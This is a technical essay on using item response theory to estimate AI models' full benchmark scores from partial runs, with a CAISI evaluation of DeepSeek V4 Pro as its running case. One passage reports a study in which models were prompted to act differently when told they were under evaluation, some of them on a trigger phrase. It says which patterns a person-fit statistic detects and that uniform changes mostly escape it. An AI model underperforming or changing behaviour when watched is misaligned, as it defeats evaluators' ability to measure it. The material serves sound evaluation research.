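Suppose the new model in the invented example has memorised ten of the 20 middle-group tasks it attempted. It solves all ten instead of about three, so its total rises from 35 to 42. Its estimated ability rises from 0 to 0.67, which raises the predictions for the 225 missing tasks. The imputed score is now 45%, but a full run would have given about 38% if none of the missing tasks were contaminated. Imputation extends the advantage from memorisation to tasks the model has never seen, whereas plain counting includes each memorised task only once.

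Contamination of the calibration models instead makes tasks look easier than they are. Suppose that these models all have an ability of 0, and that half of them have memorised a task with a true difficulty of 1. The others solve it 27% of the time, so the overall success rate is 63% and the estimated difficulty is −0.55. An uncontaminated new model with an ability of 0 then has a predicted chance of 63% on that task instead of 27%. If the new model attempts the task and fails, the failure lowers its estimated ability too much. The imputed score can therefore be too high or too low, depending on which tasks the new model attempted.

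Scores can be stable even when models have trained on the test questions. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark with problems from a popular tutorial site. Its rankings barely change from run to run, but the top models are the ones that trained on the site. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted an IRT model to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks and reported contamination in many of them. However, they had only 12 models, which is few for distinguishing memorised questions from unusually easy ones.

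A more direct test compares tasks a model could have seen with tasks it couldn't have, at the same calibrated difficulty. This is a test for differential item functioning in which the groups differ in their exposure to the tasks. CAISI's report contains a similar comparison of whole benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On CAISI's own suite, which includes non-public tests, it performed similarly to GPT-5, which came out about eight months before V4 Pro. Contamination could produce such a gap, but DeepSeek could also have selected benchmarks on which its model does well.

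CAISI describes two of its nine benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, as held out and uncontaminated. It doesn't describe CTF-Archive-Diamond this way. That benchmark's challenges come from an existing platform, so some solutions may have been online before V4 Pro was trained.

An evaluator who knows which tasks are contaminated can treat the model's scores on them as missing. The missing scores are ignorable if the rule for removing them depends on something like the task's publication date. Removing scores because the model did suspiciously well is riskier, since that also removes some genuine successes and makes the ability estimate too low.

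### Related tasks and related models

The likelihood multiplies one factor per task, which is correct only if a model's results on different tasks are independent once its ability is fixed. Ten capture-the-flag challenges that all depend on the same trick violate this assumption. A model's results on them will probably depend mostly on whether it knows the trick, so they contain much less information about its ability than results on ten unrelated challenges.

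Suppose the 60 attempted tasks form 12 clusters of five, and the residuals (each result minus its predicted chance of success) have a correlation of 0.2 within each cluster. A standard survey formula multiplies the variance of the ability estimate by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8, which raises its standard error from 0.29 to 0.39 logits. If the missing tasks form similar clusters of their own, the standard error of the imputed score rises from 3.6 to 4.8 points. The estimate of 35% hardly changes.

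Correlated residuals are also the way to detect the problem. Hardy and colleagues found them between pairs of tasks under all six structures. When they assigned tasks to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well. Benchmark labels therefore don't fully explain which tasks belong together, and sorting by them alone would miss some clusters. One repair is to add a small extra ability for each cluster, as the bifactor model does for each benchmark. Another is to keep the 1PL estimate and calculate its error with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters.

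The rows of the response matrix can also be related. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Hardy and colleagues call this pseudo-replication and warn that it makes estimates look more precise than they are. In their data, differences between contributors accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, and architecture for 4%. If CAISI's 35 models include several versions from the same product line, the calibration has fewer than 35 independent results per task, and the standard errors of the difficulties are larger than calculated earlier.

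### Why not use a more flexible formula?

Equal discrimination is the assumption that conflicts most clearly with the data. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* rejected it on all eight of its benchmarks. How much this affects an imputed score depends on which tasks are missing. In the invented example, the AI model attempted none of the 95 tasks in the hardest group, and the 1PL model gave it a 5% chance of solving each one. If those tasks had a discrimination of 0.5, the chance would be 18% and the imputed score 40%. If they had a discrimination of 2, the chance would be almost zero and the score 34%.

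In practice the errors are often smaller. The difficulties are fitted to reproduce how often the calibration models solved each task, so the 1PL model's predictions for a model of typical ability will be about right even when the discriminations are wrong. The errors grow for models near the top or bottom of the ability range, so they would matter more for a new frontier model than for V4 Pro, whose rating is well below that of the best model in CAISI's table.

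A 2PL model removes this bias but has to estimate a second number, discrimination, for every task from the same few results. Discrimination was also the parameter that carried over least between languages in the cross-lingual study, which is another reason for caution. Within most languages, however, the more complex formulas fitted the results better than the 1PL model did. Discrimination may therefore be real but specific to the conditions of the test.

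The evidence on prediction is mixed too. In a test by Zhou and colleagues, their neural network with four parameters per task predicted 80.0% of held-out results correctly, and a neural extension of the 1PL model predicted 79.7%. Conventional fits of the four-parameter formula predicted only about 72%. The method of fitting seems to have mattered more than the number of parameters. CAISI's claim of strong predictive performance for the 1PL model is therefore plausible, but only CAISI can confirm it, by hiding some results from its own matrix and publishing how well the 1PL and 2PL models predict them. A compromise would be a 2PL model with a prior that pulls every discrimination towards the same value, so that a task departs from the 1PL model only if its results are strong evidence for a different value.

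Guessing requires a different correction. On a four-option question whose difficulty is three logits above a model's ability, the 1PL model predicts a 5% chance of success. With a floor of 25% for guessing, the chance is 29%. The four-parameter formula also adds a ceiling:

p = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − δ)),

where c is the floor and d is the highest chance that even an extremely capable model can reach. A ceiling below 1 makes sense for questions with wrong answer keys and for environments that sometimes break.

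These additions rarely seem worthwhile. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that adding a floor improved the fit on only one of its eight benchmarks, and adding both a floor and a ceiling improved it on none, even though the criterion it used penalises extra parameters fairly lightly. Its benchmarks mostly ask for free-form answers, however, so the result may not apply to multiple-choice tests such as GPQA-Diamond. The four models in CAISI's May table score 87% or more on that benchmark and rarely need to guess, but weaker models in the calibration set may guess some answers correctly, which would make the hard questions seem easier than they are.

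### Flagging an unlikely pattern of results

Person-fit statistics check whether one model's results make sense at its estimated ability. The most common one, l_z, starts from the log of the likelihood:

l = Σ [ y_j log p_j + (1 − y_j) log(1 − p_j) ].

The analyst subtracts the value that the IRT model predicts on average and divides by the standard deviation that it predicts:

l_z = (l − E) / √V, where E = Σ [ p_j log p_j + (1 − p_j) log(1 − p_j) ] and V = Σ p_j(1 − p_j) · [log(p_j / (1 − p_j))]².

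A strongly negative value means that the model failed too many easy tasks and solved too many hard ones. In the invented example, the model solved 35 of 60 tasks, and the 1PL estimate of its ability is 0 no matter which 35 they were. The value of l_z does depend on which ones they were:

| Easy tasks solved (of 40) | Middle tasks solved (of 20) | l_z |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 15 | −5.5 |
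| 35 | 0 | 3.2 |

The first pattern is ordinary. The second is extremely unlikely for an AI system with an ability of 0, and the evaluator should look for a cause, such as memorised solutions or a fault that affected the easy tasks. The third is more orderly than the 1PL model predicts, which could mean that the tasks have higher discrimination than the model assumes.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested whether l_z could detect models that behaved differently on purpose. It used 196 harmful requests from the benchmark HarmBench and a system prompt that told each model it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. With the cutoff set to flag 10% of ordinary models, l_z flagged 90% of the runs in which the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase activated it. It flagged only 35% when the instruction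 applied to every request, because a model that becomes more cautious everywhere has a pattern of results that would be plausible for a different model with a higher score.

Comparing the new ability estimate with an older one for the same model caught 84% of those uniform changes. This comparison requires a trustworthy earlier test, which an evaluator won't have for a newly released model. The researchers only prompted the models to change their behaviour, and they note that a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

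The same weakness affects cyber scores. If a model has memorised solutions across all difficulties, or holds back equally on every task, its ability estimate shifts but l_z stays close to normal. The statistic also covers only the tasks the model attempted, so in the invented example, a normal l_z on the 60 results would be no evidence about the 95 hardest tasks.

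## How close have imputed scores come to full scores?

The standard way to check imputation is a hold-out test on AI models that have already attempted every task. The evaluator takes one of these models out of the calibration set, hides most of its results, imputes its full score from the remaining results, and compares the imputed score with the real one. Repeating this for many models shows how large the errors tend to be, whether or not the IRT model's assumptions hold.

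The test is too easy if the calibration set contains a close relative of the held-out model, since a new model may have no such relative. Some researchers therefore hold out a whole family of models at a time, or calibrate on older models and test on newer ones.

The choice of which results to hide also matters. In the studies below, researchers hid results at random or by a rule for choosing tasks, so the gaps were ignorable. Such a test can expose a badly fitting IRT formula, but not a bias from timeouts. An evaluator who has lost results to timeouts could imitate the loss by hiding the longest runs of each fully tested model. CAISI could also copy V4 Pro's actual gaps by hiding the same CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and every other model with complete results. The errors would give a good idea of how far off the 32% might be.

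### What average error and rank correlation leave out

Suppose that five models have full scores of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%, and two methods impute them:

| | Imputed scores (%) | Average error (points) | Worst error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 45, 55, 65, 75, 85 | 25 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Method B | 21, 29, 41, 49, 48 | 3.2 | 12 | 0.9 |

Method A ranks the models perfectly, but none of its scores can be used as a percentage. This is the main reason not to trust a high rank correlation as evidence that an imputed score is accurate. Method B is much more accurate on average, but it is off by 12 points for the best model, which may be the one the evaluator cares about.

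Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the real score. If method B reported every score with a margin of 5 points, four of its five intervals would contain the real score. That 80% coverage is too low for 95% intervals. A method can have a small average error and still have poor coverage if its intervals are too narrow.

Anyone publishing an interval with an imputed score needs to know its coverage, which is how often such intervals contain the full score, but none of the headline results below is a coverage rate. Mandujano Reyes's comparison of predicted chances of success with actual success rates comes close, but it is for single tasks rather than full scores.

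Average errors can be roughly compared with the standard errors calculated earlier. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average error, ignoring sign, is about 0.8 times the standard error. In the invented example, a standard error of 3.6 points would mean an average error of about 2.9 points, with about one model in twenty off by more than 7.

### Early results with 100 tasks

Maia Polo and colleagues ran hold-out tests on four popular benchmarks, the largest of which had about 29,000 tasks and results from 395 models. With 100 selected tasks from each component test, their best methods came within about 2 points of the full score on average. A plain average over 100 random tasks can have an average error of up to 4 points. For most methods, the errors stayed small when the researchers calibrated on older models and tested on the most recent ones.

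On MMLU, imputed scores were within 4 points of full scores for all but one of 99 held-out models, and that model had an extremely low score. A separate test used 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance, whose strengths might differ from those of the models used for calibration. Choosing tasks by their IRT parameters worked almost as well for these models as for ordinary ones, but choosing tasks by which models had solved them worked noticeably worse.

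Kipnis and colleagues applied a similar idea in metabench (2025), which picks the tasks that give the most information at different levels of ability. According to *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026), their data covered 28,632 tasks and 5,055 models, including variants of the same model.

### WILD: predicting tests that the model never took

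Krumdick and colleagues built a response matrix called WILD, in which 65 models from 26 organisations each attempted 109,564 tasks. The paper itself uses "tasks" to mean 163 groups of questions, such as the astronomy part of MMLU, but "subtests" is a clearer name for these groups.

In each of 20 repetitions, the researchers calibrated a multidimensional IRT model on 55 AI models and held out 10 others. Each held-out model attempted only 16 questions. The procedure chose each question based on the model's earlier answers, selecting the one expected to most reduce the uncertainty in the predictions. The IRT model then predicted the held-out model's scores on 112 subtests from which it had attempted no questions. The average error was below 7 points, and it fell below 6 when the held-out model attempted 128 questions.

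That is impressive for 16 questions, but an average error of 7 points is about as large as the gap between GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on CTF-Archive-Diamond. It also concerns missing benchmarks, which CAISI doesn't impute. V4 Pro's situation is closer to another of the paper's tests, in which the model attempts some questions from one subtest and the method predicts its score on others from the same subtest. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

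| Method | 16 questions | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 2PL, with informative questions | 5.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Multidimensional IRT, with informative questions | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Average score, pulled towards other models' average | 8.5 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

With 128 questions, the 1PL model does almost as well as the more complex models. Its disadvantage with 16 questions may arise partly because the other two IRT methods selected questions using a rule that favours informative ones. So CAISI's choice of the 1PL model looks reasonable if V4 Pro attempted much of the benchmark.

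These errors are larger than an evaluator should expect for a full score. Krumdick and colleagues compared each prediction with the model's results on 128 hidden questions, and a score from 128 questions depends partly on luck. If a model's true success rate on a subtest is 70%, a forecaster who knew that rate exactly would still miss its score on 128 random questions by about 3.2 points on average. An imputed full score also includes the model's real results, which have no such error.

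WILD is limited evidence for a case like V4 Pro's because its questions are mostly short and its main analysis leaves out models built for explicit reasoning. A small trial with one such model, Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy on 16 subtests. The hardest model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model trained for mathematics. If every calibration model failed a question, the method predicted that the new model would fail it too, which would be risky for a model stronger than all of them.

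### Software-engineering agents

Repairing a bug in a large program takes an AI agent many steps, as a capture-the-flag challenge does. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested imputation on four versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in software projects. They calibrated on three quarters of the agents, then predicted each remaining agent's full score from its attempts at 10% of the tasks.

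Their method, PTA-IRT, uses the logs of earlier runs as well as whether those runs succeeded. A language model first summarises each log, including which files the agent looked at, what it changed and what path it took. A neural network then learns how these summaries relate to the difficulty and discrimination of the tasks. To choose tasks for a new agent, the method groups the benchmark's tasks by how often earlier agents succeeded on them, and takes the most informative tasks from each group in proportion to the group's size. It then estimates a single ability from the new agent's results on the chosen tasks and predicts the agent's chance of success on every task in the benchmark.

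The average errors with 10% of the tasks, in percentage points, were:

| | Lite | Verified | Full | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 300 | 500 | 2,294 | 730 |
| Agents | 35 | 70 | 14 | 14 |
| PTA-IRT | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 21.7 | 13.0 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 16.4 | 23.5 | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| Variational inference | 23.9 | 14.2 | 28.1 | 22.6 |
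| Deep-IRT (a neural network) | 30.5 | 19.1 | 36.2 | 28.9 |
| Random 10%, plain average (calculated) | up to 6.9 | up to 5.4 | up to 2.5 | up to 4.4 |

The last row gives the average error to expect if an agent that solves half the benchmark is run on a random tenth of the tasks and scored by the percentage it solves. The error would be smaller for stronger or weaker agents. This row is not from the study, which doesn't compare its method with a random sample.

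By this measure, PTA-IRT did well on Lite, Verified and Pro but worse than a random sample on Full, where a tenth of the benchmark is already 229 tasks. All the other IRT methods did worse than a random sample on all four benchmarks, as did three further methods in the study that are not in the table. An IRT estimate uses more information than a plain average, but these results show that it can still be less accurate.

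This problem doesn't show up in the rankings. On the full SWE-bench, variational inference had a rank correlation of 0.982 with the true order. Its other rank measure implies that it ordered 88 of the 91 pairs of agents correctly, compared with 89 for PTA-IRT. But its scores were off by an average of 28.1 points, compared with 4.8 for PTA-IRT. A leaderboard that shows only the order of the agents could use either method, but only PTA-IRT's percentages were accurate enough to publish.

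### Why the choice of tasks mattered most

Duan and colleagues also changed one part of PTA-IRT at a time to see what each contributed:

| Version | Average error on Lite | Average over the four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| No run summaries when choosing tasks | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| No run summaries when estimating ability | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Most informative tasks overall, with no groups | 19.6 | 17.6 |
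| Tasks chosen by clustering success rates | 18.2 | 17.1 |

Task choice affected PTA-IRT's accuracy more than the run summaries, which the paper credits for the method's gains. Changing how the method chose tasks raised the average error by about 13 points, while removing the summaries from either step raised it by less than 3. With poorly chosen tasks, PTA-IRT was no better than the ordinary maximum likelihood fit. Much of the gap between PTA-IRT and the other IRT methods may therefore come from which tasks the agents attempted.

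According to the paper, a rule that only maximises information picks tasks that are too hard and too similar. If the IRT model were exactly right, these choices would do little harm, because the model would correct for the tasks' difficulty. The large errors suggest that the fitted curves were wrong and that a balanced choice of tasks compensated for their errors.

The invented example shows how this can happen, again assuming that the 95 hardest tasks have a discrimination of 0.5, so a model with an ability of 0 solves 18% of them instead of 5%. With the original 60 tasks, the imputed score of 35% is 4 to 5 points too low. If the model had instead attempted 20 tasks from each group, it would have solved about 39% of them on average. The 1PL fit would match that average on the attempted tasks. It would also predict an average of 39% on the missing tasks, because they have the same mix of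 difficulties. The imputed score would therefore be 39%, which is correct. The curve would still be wrong for each group, but the errors would cancel in the total.

If the 1PL model is right, this protection raises the standard error from 3.6 to 4.4 points, because the hardest tasks provide less information about a model with an ability of 0. The increase seems small compared with the errors in Duan and colleagues' results.

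Clustering by success rate would presumably also cover a range of difficulties, yet it did almost as badly as ignoring the groups. Covering the range may not be enough, and the proportions may matter too. But this comparison comes from a single study with few agents. On Full and Pro, the researchers calibrated thousands of task parameters, including difficulties, on 10 or 11 agents at a time. They also kept only agents with complete, readable logs, so their data provide little evidence about agents whose runs often break.

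SWE-bench Lite comes closest to CAISI's situation, with 300 tasks and 35 agents against 285 tasks and 35 models. With 30 attempted tasks, PTA-IRT's average error there was 4.5 points, which is encouraging and slightly better than the 5.3 points implied by the standard error of 6.6 calculated earlier for 30 random tasks on the invented benchmark. But CAISI hasn't said that it used run logs or chose V4 Pro's tasks in proportion to their difficulty. If a technical fault or a budget limit decided which tasks V4 Pro attempted, the mix could be uneven, and the larger errors in the study would be more relevant. The study also doesn't test CAISI's own method directly, because the researchers labelled their standard IRT results by how they fitted the model and not by whether it was 1PL or 2PL.

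### A 1PL model that failed on translation

*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* tests the 1PL model on four parts of HELM-Lite, a collection of language model tests, with 93 to 95 models for each part. The researchers held out whole families at a time, such as all the Llama models, so that related models could not help the prediction. They drew 1,024 random subsets of each size and averaged the errors.

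They compared IRT with a plain average over the same subset and with a method of their own, called DKPS. DKPS ignores whether the answers are right. It turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, measures how similar the new model's answers are to the stored answers of older models, and predicts the score from the scores of models that answer in a similar way. With 64 tasks, the average errors in percentage points were:

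| Test | Guess the other models' average | Plain average over the subset | 1PL | DKPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 9.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 13.1 | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 23.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| WMT-14 (translation) | 4.9 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 1.6 |

On law, medicine and mathematics, the 1PL model was better than the plain average by less than one point. On translation, it was more than six times worse, and it would have been more accurate to skip the test and report the average score of the other AI models.

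Increasing the number of translation tasks from 16 to 64 reduced the plain average's error from 3.5 to 2.0 points, but the 1PL model's error fell only from 13.3 to 12.8. This error is almost certainly a bias, because it barely shrank with more results.

The paper doesn't explain the failure, but the scoring may well have caused it. WMT-14 was the only one of the four tests that gave partial credit, using BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a translation matches a reference. The researchers used the published software from Maia Polo and colleagues, who handle partial credit by counting scores above a cutoff as successes.

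A cutoff can exaggerate small differences between models. Suppose a typical model's translations score 0.20 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10. To keep the average at 0.20, 20% of the translations must count as successes, which puts the cutoff at about 0.28. A slightly better model that averages 0.25 would have about 37% of its translations above the cutoff, so its imputed score would be about 12 points too high, however many tasks it attempted. If something like this caused the failure on WMT-14, it shouldn't affect CTF-Archive-Diamond, where each result is already a success or a failure. A benchmark such as PortBench would be more at risk.

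The researchers reduced the risk by adding the IRT ability to DKPS and mixing the prediction with the plain average. With 64 tasks, this combination had errors of 3.1 to 4.2 points on law, medicine and mathematics, and 1.3 on translation.

### Accuracy on a selected subset is not an imputed score

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used IRT to select the more informative half of the tasks in each language and subject, then compared each model's plain accuracy on that half with its accuracy on all the tasks. The comparison did not use imputed scores, so its errors do not show a failure of imputation. On the multiple-choice questions of Global MMLU, accuracy on the subset averaged 6.5 points below full accuracy when the tasks were selected with the 1PL model and 8.0 points above it with the 2PL model. The typical error for a single model was larger, at 9.8 and 11.7 points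 respectively, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the averages.

This study didn't impute any scores. The 1PL rule gives priority to tasks that a model of average ability has an even chance of solving, and most MMLU questions are easier than that for these models. A model's percentage on the selected half is therefore lower than on the full test. The invented example had the opposite bias, with the 58% higher than the full score because the attempted tasks were mostly easy. An imputed score would use the task difficulties to correct for the selection, but the study doesn't report how accurate it would have been.

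The selected tasks preserved the order of the models well. With the 1PL rule, the median rank correlation between the subset and the full test was 1.000 on Global MMLU, even though the percentages were off. When the researchers selected tasks using 80% of the models and checked the other 20%, the 2PL rule overstated accuracy by 10.0 points on average and the 3PL rule by 18.1. The raw percentage on an IRT-selected subset could therefore be far from the full score, even if the IRT model fits well.

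## When is a random sample better than an IRT estimate?

An evaluator who can still choose which tasks to run may not need IRT at all. The simplest way to estimate a full score is to draw tasks at random, run the model on them and report the percentage it solves. If the model solves a share p of n tasks drawn from a benchmark of N, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n · (N − n)/(N − 1) ).

The second factor is the finite-population correction. It shrinks the error as the sample covers more of the benchmark, because only the missing tasks can still change the score. Suppose that a model attempts 60 random tasks out of 285 and solves 21, or 35%. The first factor alone gives an error of 6.2 percentage points, and the correction reduces it to 5.5, so the 95% interval runs from 24% to 46%. (For tasks of this kind in general, the error stays at 6.2.)

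This estimate needs no calibration set and no assumption about ability. IRT can be more precise, though. For random samples from the invented benchmark, with exact difficulties and a correct 1PL model, the standard errors in predicting one full run are:

| Tasks attempted | Plain average | 1PL estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| 60 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| 120 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 250 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The IRT estimate's error is about a fifth smaller than the plain average's. An evaluator using a plain average would need 84 tasks to match the accuracy of IRT with 60. If each task takes a few minutes, running 24 more is probably less trouble than calibrating 285 task difficulties.

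IRT gains its precision by adjusting for chance imbalances in the sample, such as 24 easy tasks instead of 20. The evaluator can instead prevent these imbalances by drawing 20 tasks at random from each difficulty group. The plain average of this stratified sample also has an error of 4.4 points. This method uses the difficulty estimates only to sort tasks into groups, so mistakes in them make the average less precise but don't bias it.

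A plain average can't correct for a subset that wasn't chosen at random. On the original subset, which had no hard tasks, the average was 58%, while the IRT estimate was 35%.

A random subset can still be easier or harder than the whole benchmark. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) points out that reusing such a subset shifts many models' scores in the same direction, so testing more models doesn't average the error away. Its method, BestRand, draws several random subsets and keeps the one whose average scores best match a reference value.

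### Are subset averages confounded with difficulty?

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* argues for IRT over subset averages, with data on 183 language models and 22 datasets. In one experiment, the researchers drew two separate sets of 50 random questions and used a model's results on the first set to predict which questions it would answer correctly in the second. Predictions from the 1PL ability had an AUC of 0.78, while those from the average score had an AUC of 0.5, no better than guessing. The paper concludes that the average is highly sensitive to the choice of questions.

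I don't think that follows from the result, some readers might say, and they would be right.

The average gives every question the same predicted chance of a correct answer, say 60%, so it can't rank one question above another. Its AUC is 0.5 no matter how accurate the average is. Methods score higher in this experiment if they can tell which questions are hard, and the paper's baselines show that much of the predictive power came from question difficulty rather than the models' abilities.

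In a second, more relevant experiment, the researchers built 50 easy and 50 hard subsets of 100 questions each from every dataset and scored a held-out model on all of them. The IRT estimates agreed with the model's ability on the full dataset, while the averages were often far from it. The paper is right about these subsets because they weren't random. Its practical examples are similar: hospitals that can't share their test data, and security testers who adapt their attacks to each model. The researchers also accept that averages allow a valid comparison when every model attempts the same subset.

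The paper reports that adaptive testing cut the number of questions needed by half on average and by up to 82%. But this result comes from 200 simulated test-takers, and the goal was a reliable estimate of ability, not an accurate percentage score. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) distinguishes between these goals. Classical test theory estimates accuracy by averaging results, while IRT estimates an underlying ability.

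Neither a random sample nor an IRT estimate fixes a problem in the benchmark itself. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight sets of questions and found that scores on the original and reworded questions differed systematically in 38 of the 56 combinations, by as much as 15 points. Even an estimate that exactly matches the full score contains that error.

### When the new model is stronger than all the old ones

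Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a full score on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In the first test, they calibrated on a random three quarters of the models and predicted the rest. In the second, they calibrated on the weakest half and predicted the strongest 30%. They call these interpolation and extrapolation. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

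| Method | Interpolation, 50 tasks | Interpolation, 200 tasks | Extrapolation, 50 tasks | Extrapolation, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression learns from the calibration models how results on the sampled tasks relate to the full score. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) uses the random sample to correct the regression's predictions.

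With similar models, IRT clearly beat the plain average, and the simple regression did better still with 50 tasks. Picking the best of 10,000 random subsets reduced the regression's error only slightly, from 2.9 to 2.7 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing tasks cleverly matters little. Mandujano Reyes also found that neither of two IRT selection rules reliably beat random selection at recovering a ranking of models. Task choice mattered most in Duan and colleagues' results on software agents, but their worst selection rules produced unbalanced sets, which random sampling tends to avoid.

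With stronger models, the regression's error more than quadrupled. The IRT methods' error grew much less, but they no longer beat the plain average, even with more tasks. p-IRT was half a point worse than the plain average with 50 tasks and a full point worse with 200. Random error shrinks as the sample grows, so the remaining error was probably bias.

In Zhang and colleagues' extrapolation results, a plain average with twice as many tasks comfortably beats every other method. They say the same is true in interpolation, but there it roughly ties with the IRT methods and does worse than the regression, which had an average error of 2.9 points with 50 tasks, against 3.3 for a plain average with 100.

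### Why extrapolation is hard

A regression can badly underestimate a new model that is much stronger than the calibration models. Suppose that the calibration models score 25% on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that a random sample of 60 tasks has a typical error of 5 points. The best linear prediction moves each result 28% of the way towards the 25% average, to correct for luck in the sample. For models like those in the calibration set, this reduces the typical error from 5.0 to 4.2 points. But a new model with a true score of 70% gets a prediction of about 57%.

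More tasks would reduce this pull towards the average, but the study's regression was still off by 11.1 points with 200 tasks. It probably also learned which questions separate weak models from one another, which may be little help in measuring strong ones.

IRT is somewhat protected from error when a model is more able than those in the calibration set, because its curve specifies how the chance of success keeps rising with ability. How much this helps depends on whether the curve has the right slope at those higher abilities, and on the prior for tasks that no calibration model solved.

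Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, repeated the test with 30 calibration models and a tenth of the tasks. They also held out whole model families without requiring the new models to be stronger. The average errors were:

| Method | Similar models | New family | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
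| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Their regression, with selected tasks | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

Testing models from a new family hardly affected the accuracy of any of these methods, but testing stronger models made the regression much less accurate and gp-IRT less accurate than the plain average. (The new-family test used six benchmarks and the others seven.) Bowyer and colleagues recommend their regression for ordinary use and treat extrapolation as a separate problem. That is reasonable for a developer comparing checkpoints, but less so for an evaluator who mostly tests new frontier models.

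V4 Pro is closer to the middle column. It came from a different developer than the American models in CAISI's table, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both scored well above it on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The extrapolation results are therefore weaker evidence against its imputed score of 32% than they would be against an imputed score for GPT-5.5. However, the extrapolation tests used leaderboard questions, not long cyber tasks.

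The most favourable setting for IRT is repeated testing of one evolving system. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent whose 519-question benchmark takes about three hours to run. They calibrated on 287 runs from the first 28 days and tested on 287 from the next 24. With 100 questions, adaptive testing with the 1PL model was off by 2.92 points on average, almost the same as the 2.94 points for a random sample. A 2PL model with several abilities reduced the error to 1.97 points. With 200 questions, the error was 1.37 points for the 1PL model, 1.79 for a random sample and 1.03 for the 2PL model.

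They nevertheless deployed a fixed set of questions spread evenly across the difficulty range, because it was simpler to operate. With 200 questions and gp-IRT scoring, the error was 1.40 points, and a weighted average of the same questions did about as well. This fits the calculation for the stratified sample, in which little error is left for IRT to correct once the mix of difficulties is right.

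A new benchmark has no past results for calibrating an IRT model. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this objection to methods that rely on earlier scores. They also found that IRT-based descriptions of questions were unstable when learned from only 18 models. They instead select questions by text similarity, but a random sample requires neither earlier scores nor text comparisons.

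### Correcting predictions with a random sample

Evaluators don't have to choose between the two approaches. Let f_j be the predicted chance of success on task j, from an IRT model or any other source. With a random sample of n tasks, the corrected score is

S_c = (1/N) · Σ f_j (all tasks) + (1/n) · Σ (y_j − f_j) (sampled tasks).

The first term is the score that the predictions imply for the whole benchmark. The second is their average error (actual minus predicted) on the sampled tasks. Because the sample is random, this differs from the average error over the whole benchmark only by chance, so adding it removes the bias, whatever its cause. The AIPW formula that Zhang and colleagues used can be rearranged into this one, and prediction-powered inference applies the same idea to predictions from machine learning models.

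Suppose a random sample from the invented benchmark happens to contain 24 easy, 18 middling and 18 hard tasks, and the model solves 24 of the 60, for a plain average of 40%. Predictions for an ability of 0 average 39% on the sample and 35% on the full benchmark. The model did about one point better than predicted on the sample, so we add one point to 35% and get a corrected score of 36%. The correction removes most of the error that came from drawing a sample easier than the full benchmark.

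Now suppose the evaluator takes the ability from mathematics results and uses 1 instead of 0. The predictions then average 50% over the benchmark. An imputed score that combined them with results from 60 random tasks would average about 47%, when the right answer is 35%. The corrected score would average 35%, with a standard error of 4.5 points instead of 4.4. The bad predictions barely increase the standard error because they are too high by similar amounts on every group of tasks.

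The standard error uses the formula for a random sample, but with the variance of the prediction errors, y − f, in place of p(1 − p). If the predictions are well scaled, the variance falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and results. In the invented example ρ is 0.6, so the variance falls by 36% and the standard error by a fifth. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the standard error as much as running about five times as many tasks. Predictions unrelated to the results can make the estimate noisier than a plain average, unless the evaluator scales them down.

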